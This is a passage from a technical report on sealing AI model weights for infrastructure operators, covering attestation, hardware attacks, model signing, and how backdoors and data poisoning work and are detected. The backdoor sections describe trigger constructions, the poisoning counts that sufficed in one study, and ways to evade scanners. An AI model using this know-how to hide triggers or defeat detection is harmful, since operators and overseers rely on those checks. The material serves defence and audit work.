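A utility that runs its own servers fills the second and third roles at once. If it also administers the key service because the service is on-site, the separation largely disappears. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the vendor loses its assurance whenever another party hosts a key service protected only by software rules, since the host could decrypt the weights itself. An on-site key service therefore needs its own protected hardware, such as a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys), and a policy controlled by the vendor or a neutral third party. Another option is to generate and keep the key inside the trusted execution environment that runs the model, although this is harder to engineer.

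### What the design does not stop

NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the vendor. Attestation proves that the approved software is running, and the vendor chose that software. If the approved inference server secretly stores prompts, it will still pass attestation. The operator's main technical defence is control over which network connections the virtual machine may open, which NVIDIA's design gives to the operator.

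The operator can also ask to read the source code of the protected program that decrypts and runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making this program a general loader that works with any model, and letting all parties audit it. It should contain no secrets, because anyone could extract them from the program's image. The operator can then check the program that handles its data, while the vendor keeps its training code and model private.

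Reading the source is useful only if the running program was built from it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, so the operator can compile its own copy of the loader and compare its fingerprint with that of the running one. The AI company Cohere says in *Remote Attestation* that the image for an encrypted service it offers is open source and reproducible. NVIDIA considers signed images and agreed measurements sufficient in most cases, but accepts that high-assurance deployments may also need source review or an outside audit.

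Vulnerable inference code endangers both the vendor and the operator, because an attacker who takes over the server from inside the protected environment can read the weights and the prompts. Fixing the flaw is not enough unless the vendor also removes the old image's measurements from the key-release policy. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old image again, since its signature is still valid, and exploit the same flaw.

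A compromised administrator of the verifier or key service can approve any software. Requiring two people to approve each policy change reduces this risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it, which works better for a dangerous model than for one that must be able to restart at any hour.

NVIDIA also excludes side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing or power consumption that can sometimes reveal what a protected program is doing. The design also does not guarantee availability, because whoever runs the machines can switch them off, block the network or refuse to start the image. An infrastructure operator would be unlikely to accept a system it could not switch off.

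### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for the same problem, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes an OPAQUE executive's summary, "WCM protects the model from the customer." The vendor signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine that proves it meets them. The exchange resembles NVIDIA's, with a single-use challenge, signed measurements and a temporary key for the reply. The vendor can also withdraw access if the conditions change.

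OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec concludes that passing the tests confirms the code's logic, and that confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine the vendor plans to use. An operator considering WCM should ask for that test on its own servers, including attempts with old firmware and a modified image, which ought to fail.

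### Anthropic's loader and AWS's Nitro

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's approach. Most of its inference software changes often and would be hard to audit after every change, so the design keeps it outside the protected area. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by an internal build server, which is set up to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

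This is early research, and Anthropic said it was too soon to predict what products would come of it. Pattern Labs helped write the accompanying report, which is a set of design principles, not an audit of a working system. The design relies on Anthropic's computing suppliers for physical security and the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established.

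AWS makes stronger claims about a system already in use. Its Nitro system combines custom cards, a security chip and a minimal hypervisor, and Wheatley reports that the "Zero Operator Access" of the AI Factories depends on the seventh generation, Nitro v7. At the launch on 1 December 2026, the chief executive spoke mostly about speed. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes him on bandwidth of up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of the previous version, but the quoted remarks on security are only general.

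Some of the claims about Nitro have outside support. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's security claims, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an Amazon engineer. The review came more than three years before Nitro v7. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), Trail of Bits examined a related product that isolates part of a customer's virtual machine. The firm found potential bugs that could compromise such an enclave and noted that attacks can come from the customer machine hosting it.

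In 2026, AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart. AWS engineers wrote 330,000 lines of computer-checked mathematical proof that the engine lets no unauthorised information pass between virtual machines. This is much stronger evidence than testing, though it covers only the properties that AWS chose to state. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

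| Claim | Outside verification |
|---|---|
| Amazon staff cannot reach customers' data on Nitro | NCC Group's 2023 architecture review |
| The Nitro Isolation Engine separates virtual machines | Computer-checked proofs by AWS; outside inspection planned |
| The same protection holds for Nitro v7 | The launch coverage names none |
| Anthropic's loader keeps weights secret | None published; the design is still research |
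| WCM releases keys only to approved hardware | Anyone can test the logic; the hardware runs are OPAQUE's own |

Most of this evidence doesn't show whether a vendor can protect a sealed model from its customer. AWS built Nitro to protect customers from Amazon, but Anthropic also has to consider a customer who might want its weights.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured the slowdown on its HGX B300 servers with Intel TDX, running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a Chinese open model with 397 billion parameters. It compared tokens per second with protection on and off, for two prompt lengths and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

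| Prompt and answer length, in tokens | Smallest loss of throughput | Largest loss | Average over seven loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 and 1,024 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level. Even the worst result is a modest loss of performance for most operators. The comparison system also ran in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any performance lost by moving from a physical server to a virtual one.

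The delay comes mainly from encrypting each instruction and data transfer to the GPU. Small jobs slow down proportionally more because the fixed delay is a larger share of their total running time. A utility's tiny forecasting model might therefore slow down by a higher percentage than Qwen did on the same GPU, although it could avoid the GPU by running in the main processor's protected memory. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay later requests.

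### Sites with no outside connection

Most published systems are designed to contact the hardware manufacturers over the internet. Cohere's software uses an NVIDIA service to check the GPU's measurements. On Intel machines it also needs a token from an Intel service, and each token is valid for only a few minutes. An air-gapped control centre, which has no link to outside networks, can use neither service.

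A local verifier can generate the nonce, but the reference values and certificates have to come from outside. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* tells air-gapped customers to store the GPU reference values locally in advance. These customers also need a local key service, lists of revoked certificates, and a way to bring in firmware updates, usually on media that staff check and carry in by hand.

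A stored revocation list becomes out of date. If a manufacturer revokes a vulnerable firmware version on 3 March and the next delivery is on 1 April, the local verifier will keep accepting that version for four weeks. A strict verifier could reject a list more than seven days old, but then the model might fail to start because a delivery was late.

Expiring keys create the same conflict. Suppose staff deliver a renewal every T days, and a delivery can be up to d days late. To avoid an interruption, each key must remain valid for at least

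L = T + d

With monthly deliveries and an allowance of 15 days, L is 45 days. If the vendor decides to withdraw access the day after a renewal, an uncooperative operator can keep using the model for another 44 days. A shorter period lets the vendor withdraw access sooner but makes an accidental shutdown more likely. Enforcing any period requires a protected clock, because the operator could otherwise set the date back.

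An expired key does not by itself stop a model that is already running, because the decrypted weights remain in memory. The vendor has to build a shutdown mechanism into the image, and the operator should check whether it exists. The contract should state how long the operator may keep using the model after a dispute or bankruptcy.

The more immediate danger is a restart after a blackout. The servers lose the contents of their protected memory and have to obtain the key again, perhaps while communications are down and engineers need the model most. The verifier and key service therefore need backup power and spare machines, and the operator should rehearse a complete restart with every outside link disconnected.

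Security patches need similar planning. NVIDIA warns that a change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server changes the measurements, and somebody must approve the new ones before the service releases production keys again. An operator that installs an urgent patch without coordinating with the vendor can lock itself out. It is safer for the vendor to approve the new measurements first. The operator then updates a standby machine, confirms that it receives the key and moves the work to it. The vendor withdraws approval for the old version only after the move.

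### Physical attacks

In late 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the hardware behind these systems. In all three, the attacker had to control the server's software and open the server to place a small device between the processor and its memory modules. The device for Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, used about $50 in parts. Those for WireTap and TEE.fail, both from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost less than $1,000 each.

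Battering RAM defeated memory encryption on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP in servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types in common use. It could also make a tampered AMD virtual machine pass attestation. WireTap extracted the secret key that an Intel machine uses to sign its attestation evidence. TEE.fail extended such attacks to DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX, which NVIDIA used in its speed tests. It also showed that an attacker with stolen signing keys could make software appear to run on a protected NVIDIA GPU when it did not.

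Losing a signing key is worse than losing the contents of one machine's memory, because whoever holds the key can write false evidence, with approved measurements and a fresh nonce, and the key service will send the model's key to an unprotected machine. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it. If the policy accepts any genuine chip of an approved type, a key stolen from a chip bought elsewhere may also work. A vendor can prevent this by accepting only chips it has individually approved, but the operator still has those chips and might extract a key from one of them.

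Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. NVIDIA also says its architecture does not protect against physical attacks. The problem was still open in September 2026, when OPAQUE referred users of its standard to the published research without claiming a solution.

Intel's advice is reasonable for a company renting computers in a large cloud. The company worries about remote intruders and dishonest administrators, and guards and cameras keep most people away from the machines. But with sealed delivery to an operator, the party the vendor wants to keep out owns the building, employs the guards and may have the server for years. Anthropic's design relies on its computing suppliers for physical security, and in an operator's own server room, the operator would be that supplier.

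The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make reading protected data "economically or logically unattractive" rather than impossible, in a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. The $1,000 of equipment costs very little compared with training a leading model, although the attacks also take considerable skill. Most regulated utilities have little reason to try, because they would risk their licence and a lawsuit for something they are already allowed to use. The greater danger may be a bribed employee, a maintenance contractor or a government that can order the operator to give it access.

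For models whose theft would be dangerous, earlier RAND research on securing weights recommends trusted execution environments with protection against physical attack. The 2025 results suggest the affected Intel and AMD servers do not meet that standard on their own. A vendor can add locked cabinets, tamper-evident seals, alarms and inspections. These make an attack slower and easier to detect, but they too depend on the operator's cooperation. A vendor that would suffer serious harm from one leaked copy should probably not put the model in a building it does not control. For the maker of a load forecaster, encryption that prevents ordinary copying may be enough.

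### Other ways to keep a copy from working

Vendors can also tie a model to a single chip. *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) does this with a physically unclonable function, which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number that only one chip produces. The vendor combines some of the weights with that number, bit by bit, using an operation called XOR. If a weight begins 1011 and the chip's number begins 0110, the stored value begins 1101. Applying 0110 again restores 1011. Another chip produces a different number, so it gets the wrong weight.

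In an example from the paper, accuracy falls from 97% to 75% when the weights are wrong. The test used a simulated chip, and the method resists only an attacker who has the file but cannot watch the model run, which an operator can do. A copy on the wrong hardware keeps answering, but less accurately. Dorfmeister and colleagues chose this to make the protection harder to notice. For infrastructure, a model that refuses to start would be safer, because if a technician replaces a failed part and nobody encrypts the model again for the new one, a control room could receive bad estimates with no warning.

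Splitting a model between a secure computer and an ordinary one reduces the amount of protected hardware it needs. The SLIP method of Refael and colleagues divides the weight tables mathematically so that the secure computer holds the most valuable part but does little of the arithmetic, and the ordinary computer does the rest. Every answer requires both computers, so an air-gapped operator cannot use the model if the secure computer is at the vendor's site. If it is at the operator's site, it faces the same physical risks as any other sealed machine.

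Encrypted computation would avoid the need for protected hardware during the calculation, because the machine never decrypts the weights. Some encryption schemes allow this for simple sums. For a model with two whole-number weights, w₁ and w₂, anyone can compute

E(w₁)^x₁ · E(w₂)^x₂ = E(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where E(w) is an encrypted weight and x₁ and x₂ are the operator's inputs. The result is a correct but encrypted forecast, so somebody with the vendor's key still has to decrypt every answer. Neural networks also need steps such as ReLU, which require far slower schemes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that this technique, called homomorphic encryption, was not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference.

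Zero-knowledge proofs solve a related problem. They can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model, but MIRI says they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours.

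## Checking a model that the operator cannot rebuild

The vendor keeps the training data and code, so the operator cannot rebuild the model and compare the result with the files it received. The operator has to examine those files instead.

The operator needs to know whether the files are the ones the vendor released, whether they are safe to open, and whether the model has any hidden, unwanted behaviour. Cryptography can confirm where a file came from, and a suitable format removes most of the danger in opening it. Hidden behaviour is much harder to rule out, and even a genuine file from an honest vendor can contain it.

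### Signing the files

The vendor can publish a hash (the short fingerprint described earlier) of each file so that the operator can detect any change. But an attacker who can replace the file on the vendor's download server can probably replace the published hash too.

A digital signature closes this gap. The vendor signs the hash of the model m with a private key, and the operator checks the signature s with the matching public key:

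s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = true or false

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes verification. The operator should get the public key separately from the model, for example when it signs the contract, because an attacker who supplies the model, signature and key together can make all three match.

A delivery usually contains several files, and signing each one separately makes it easy to mix versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of companies that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, therefore recommends signing a manifest that lists every file with its hash. The paper recommends a format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. This format stores the manifest and signature together in a separate file, so the vendor doesn't have to repackage the model. It also supports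 signatures made with ordinary keys or a company's own certificates, which an air-gapped site can check without an outside service.

NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, on a prototype that automatically signs models when developers upload them.

CoSAI advises checking the signature again just before loading the model, in case someone has altered the file in storage. At two gigabytes per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes 70 seconds, which a control room would have to include in its restart time.

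Any change to the model, even a harmless one, invalidates the signature. An operator that fine-tunes a model or stores its weights at lower precision has to sign and test the new version itself. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research on models that look harmless at full precision but misbehave when compressed, an attack that succeeded 88.7% of the time.

### Signed claims about training

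A vendor can also sign statements about how it made the model or how well the model performed in a test. CoSAI gives the general form of such a statement as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The signature proves who made the claim, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe it. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness.

It also says that signing makes vendors "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", which is too optimistic. If a signed model fails, the signature is good evidence that the vendor supplied the faulty file, which may help the operator's case.

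A bill of materials lists the base model, datasets and software libraries that went into a product. If researchers discover a problem in a public base model, an operator can search its bills of materials for every product built on that model. Sharif points out that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic proof of it.

His own proposal, an individual draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, would link signed records from the training data to each answer. For the training data, the vendor hashes every document, then hashes the results together in pairs until one value remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the vendor prove that a particular document was in the collection without showing the others. For a collection of 15 million documents, the proof needs about 24 hashes.

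This would not help the water company that wants to know whether a vendor trained on its incident logs without permission. The tree can prove that a document is in the signed collection, but not that a document is absent. The vendor could also sign one collection and train on another. The draft's sample record includes a field stating that screening flagged no poisoned documents, but the screening could have missed some.

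### Files that run code when opened

Python's pickle format can store almost any object, including a trained model. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include calls to named functions with given arguments. An attacker can use such a call to run commands on the computer that loads the file. The commands run during loading, before the model produces any output.

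Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this because its files contain no instructions for the loading program to follow. Each file starts with a header giving the name, size and position of each table of weights. The rest is numbers, which the program copies into memory. CoSAI mentions a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that an organisation might enforce automatically.

The vendor's signature does not protect the operator here, because a signed pickle file runs its commands just as an unsigned one does. An operator can open a pickle file on an isolated machine and convert it to the safe format, but the signature will not match the converted file. Requiring the safe format in the contract is better, because the vendor then signs the file the operator will load.

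A safe weight file can still come with dangerous software. The runtime, any container and any installation scripts are ordinary programs, so the operator needs to scan them for malware and first run them on a machine with no access to the control network. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with this kind of software as a familiar security problem that existing tools can address. It contrasts this with behaviour hidden in the weights, which a malware scanner cannot detect.

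### Backdoors and the limits of testing

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose somebody has altered the model that estimates a transformer's highest temperature. The altered model gives good estimates in every ordinary test, but reports 70 °C whenever the last four binary digits of 16 sensor readings form one secret pattern. An attacker who can adjust those readings very slightly can hide an overheating transformer.

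The pattern has 16 × 4 = 64 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possibilities. If the operator tries a million random inputs, the chance of hitting the trigger is about

10⁶ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

or one in 18 trillion. At a million tests per second, trying every pattern would take about 585,000 years.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a small language model, so that a trigger produced a chosen phrase. At every position he checked in eight ordinary prompts, the altered model and the original had the same most probable next token. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why a model with a backdoor can pass an accuracy test.

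An operator with a trusted copy of the original could detect this change immediately by comparing hashes. But if the vendor, or a dishonest employee, alters the model before signing it, the signature will be valid and the operator will have no clean copy to compare it with.

### Poisoned training data

The vendor may not know that its model has a backdoor, because an outsider can plant one by placing suitable examples in the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

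Researchers trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, yet the attack worked as well on that model as on the smallest, which was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

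The experiment does not show how many documents would plant a subtle fault in a leading model, because gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

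The numbers are low enough to worry an infrastructure vendor. If the vendor trains a language model on maintenance reports from 20 utilities, a single contractor could write 250 of them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a sufficiently skilled customer could always find a backdoor. They imagined a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train a model for approving loans, and proved two results.

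One construction works on any model, provided the customer can only query it. The dishonest vendor adds a small calculation that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the calculation changes the model's answer. Only the vendor can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

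An expert who can read the weights might notice this backdoor's signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, however, because they also proved that a vendor can build any network so that the usual training step leaves its weights unchanged.

Their other result covers customers who can read every weight and also have the training data. It applies to a simple type of network:

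h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest vendor draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest vendor instead chooses a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which turns a loan rejection into an approval.

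Telling these vectors from truly random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, relies on how hard it is to find a hidden cluster in a large random network of connections.

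Goldwasser and colleagues call the result for readable weights a proof of concept. Vendors normally train every layer of a network, and it is unknown whether such a backdoor would survive that training. The theorem therefore rules out a test that always works, but it does not show how well tests work on the models vendors sell.

A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require a cryptographic proof that the vendor ran the agreed training program. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training, and a vendor that sells its expertise will not want to agree on the program in advance.

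The operator can also weaken some backdoors without finding them, for example by averaging the model's answers over several slightly altered copies of each input. In the transformer example, rounding the readings would erase the secret pattern with little loss of accuracy. Neither defence requires access to the weights, but a vendor that expects one can choose a trigger large enough to survive it.

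### Poisoning leaves more evidence

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a more encouraging result for backdoors that enter a model only through labelled examples in its training data. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can teach another model the same rule. In experiments on language models with seven to nine billion parameters, a trigger rule that was too hard for the defender to reconstruct was also too hard for the attacker to plant.

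An operator rarely has a collection of triggered inputs, so the theorem is most useful after an attack has been discovered. It also does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training. Kaneko's result therefore limits an outsider who can only poison the data, but a dishonest vendor could still use either of these other methods.

### Scanning language models

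In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it causes (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and places each one before a set of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make its output unusually predictable and change its answer.

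The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments of it often trigger the same behavior. It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The final step needs a way to score the suspected harm. For insecure code, the team used a program that counts known weaknesses. A utility worried about bad switching advice would have to write its own scoring program. The team has tested the scanner only on language models, and Microsoft warns that it can miss triggers that vendors insert as fingerprints. An attacker could evade the scanner by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger, or to respond to any message with a certain meaning,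 such as one about a storm, instead of a fixed phrase.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address triggers based on meaning. They train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 harmless prompts. This copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on thousands of other prompts and rank groups of prompts by how much the two models' internal values differ.

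One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. These results may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak signs of the memorisation it relies on.

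Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence. It was tried on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of those five "backdoored" and the other "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so its results could support an investigation but could not clear a model for use.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a backdoor's trigger, assuming that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers that read a model's internal values have detected when a backdoor was about to act, with an AUC above 0.99. An operator could run such a classifier continuously, but the result comes from models that researchers built for the purpose, and an attacker who knew the classifier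 could train the model to evade it.

An operator can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a method that plants known backdoors in the model, which makes its internal response to the unknown backdoor more like its response to the known ones. The method then retrains the model to answer normally. This reduced the average success rate of the attacks to 4.41%, but a backdoor that works at that rate is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Retraining also changes the model, so the operator has to repeat its acceptance tests.

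### Proving limits on a small network

For a small neural network, an operator can sometimes prove that no input in a given range produces a dangerous output. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) gives the example of a network that classifies a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe. Engineers could prove that it classifies the state as safe for every combination of 0 to 200 megawatts from one generator, 0 to 100 from another and a load of 0 to 300, whereas a million tests would cover only a million of those combinations.

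A tiny hypothetical network shows how the proof works. It estimates the loading of a power line, y, as a percentage of the line's limit. Its inputs are a wind farm's output, g, and the local load, d, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, 2g − d)

h₂ = max(0, d − g)

y = 50 + 20h₁ + 10h₂

If the estimate exceeds 95%, the control system cuts the wind farm's output. The operator wants to know whether any readings, including ones that act as a secret trigger, could cause this cut.

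A quick method tracks the range of possible values through the network. Since 2g − d lies between −1 and 2, h₁ is at most 2. Since d − g lies between −1 and 1, h₂ is at most 1. The estimate therefore can't exceed 50 + 40 + 10 = 100%. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach their maximum at once.

The exact method considers whether each neuron is on or off, which gives four combinations here. Within each combination the network is a linear formula, and standard software can find its maximum:

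| h₁ | h₂ | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 50% |
| Off | On | 60% |
| On | Off | 90% |
| On | On | 70% |

The estimate never exceeds 90%, so no trigger within these ranges can cut off the wind farm.

The quick method needs only about 11,000 multiplications for the transformer model, which take far less than a thousandth of a second. The model's 128 hidden neurons can each be on or off, giving up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, combinations. Exact solvers can rule out most of these without examining them, and many neurons stay on or off throughout a narrow input range. In the worst case, though, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so an operator should ask for a trial run on the actual model and the ranges it expects to use.

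The operator also has to state a useful property. A transformer's hottest point cannot be cooler than the oil around it, so an engineer could try to prove that

estimated temperature − oil temperature ≥ 0

for every plausible set of readings. This would rule out the backdoor that reports 70 °C while the oil is at 95 °C. It would not rule out one that reports 96 °C when the true value is 130 °C. The proof also has to allow for rounding, because a computer's arithmetic differs slightly from the exact formula.

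Such proofs don't contradict the cryptographic results, which concern how the difficulty grows as networks get larger. Exhaustive reasoning can be practical for a network with a few dozen neurons, but not for a large language model. A requirement such as "gives no dangerous advice" is also hard to write as an inequality.

### What sealing takes away

The proof needs readable weights because they are the coefficients in the equations. In the example, the software cannot calculate the maximum without the numbers 2, −1, 20 and 10. An operator might copy a small sealed network from its answers, as described earlier, and analyse the copy. But the copy could lack a neuron that only the trigger activates, and that is the neuron the operator needs to find.

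| Check | Readable weights | Sealed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the vendor's signature | Yes | Yes, on the encrypted files |
| Test chosen inputs | Yes | Yes, within any query limit |
| Average answers over altered inputs | Yes | Yes, but it uses more queries |
| Scan for backdoors | Yes | Only with tools inside the protected environment |
| Prove limits on the output | Yes, for small networks | Only with tools inside the protected environment |
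| Retrain to weaken a backdoor | Yes | Only if the vendor provides for it |

Sealing the weights protects the vendor but prevents the operator from running its strongest checks. For a small model this is often not worth it, because the operator could otherwise verify the network, and the seal does little to prevent copying. The operator loses less with a large language model, because no proof is available and the scanners are unreliable even with full access.

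The two sides could reduce the conflict by running agreed analysis tools inside the protected environment. The vendor would first commit to the model by signing the hash of the unencrypted weights. The operator would choose its tests only after that, so the vendor could not prepare the model to pass them. Both sides would read the tool's source code, and the key service would release the key to that tool. Attestation could then confirm that the control room runs the same weights. Sharif's draft already includes a signed record linking the hash of the installed weights to evidence from the hardware.

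Microsoft's scanner could plausibly work on sealed models because it only runs the model and doesn't need gradients. But Microsoft designed it for models whose files the user can open, so someone would have to adapt it and test it on sealed ones. Formal verification would need a solver inside the protected environment, which adds a large program for both sides to review.

The vendor will also want to limit what the tool reports. Exact gradients would help the operator copy the model, and Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised training text, which may belong to other customers. A tool that returns only "pass" or "fail" avoids both problems, but it gives the operator no way to investigate a doubtful result. With a scanner like Tanveer's, which flagged every clean model as suspicious, someone would still have to examine the evidence.

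## Giving operators, auditors and regulators access for evaluation

When a scan of a sealed model gives a doubtful result, someone has to investigate, and what they can find out depends on what the vendor lets them see. An operator mainly wants to know whether the model will work at its own sites. An auditor or regulator may also need to check how the vendor built it.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

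| Access | What the auditor can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Measuring accuracy, finding examples of failure |
| Grey-box (partial) | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Better-guided searches for failures |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the weights, through an interface that prevents copying | Gradient attacks, study of internal values, fine-tuning |
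| White-box | The weights themselves | The same analyses, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, the vendor's staff | Checking how the vendor built and tested the model |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other four. A vendor can open its records without letting anyone touch the model, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model can reveal failures, but no finite number of queries can prove there are none. A vendor that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for the inputs that cause the worst failures. The auditor can also change the model's internal values directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger by changing inputs. Fine-tuning can bring back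 abilities that the vendor trained the model to hide, which matters for a control-room language model but hardly at all for a load forecaster.

Access to records and staff helps the auditor decide what to test. If the training data for the transformer model contain no day above 38 °C, the auditor knows to test it on hotter days. A list of the vendor's tests shows which conditions the vendor has not tried.

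Most of the evidence in the paper comes from image and language models, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal values are still imperfect. White-box access gives an auditor more ways to find problems in a large model, but the auditor still can't be certain that the model has none.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum. Such tests work on any type of model, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk than stronger access. The paper also argues that their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the model the auditor tested is the one the operator installs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that behavioural tests cannot confirm that the two are the same, so the operator still needs to compare hashes or check attestation.

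The two positions are compatible. Every operator should be able to query a model before relying on it, and the case for deeper access is stronger the more harm the model could do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after a month with the weights.

### Protecting the vendor's secrets during an audit

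Vendors reply that audits can reveal trade secrets and that some of this access is unnecessary. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for training code, which reveals little about how a finished model will behave. It is weaker against white-box access, because weights and internal values directly determine that behaviour.

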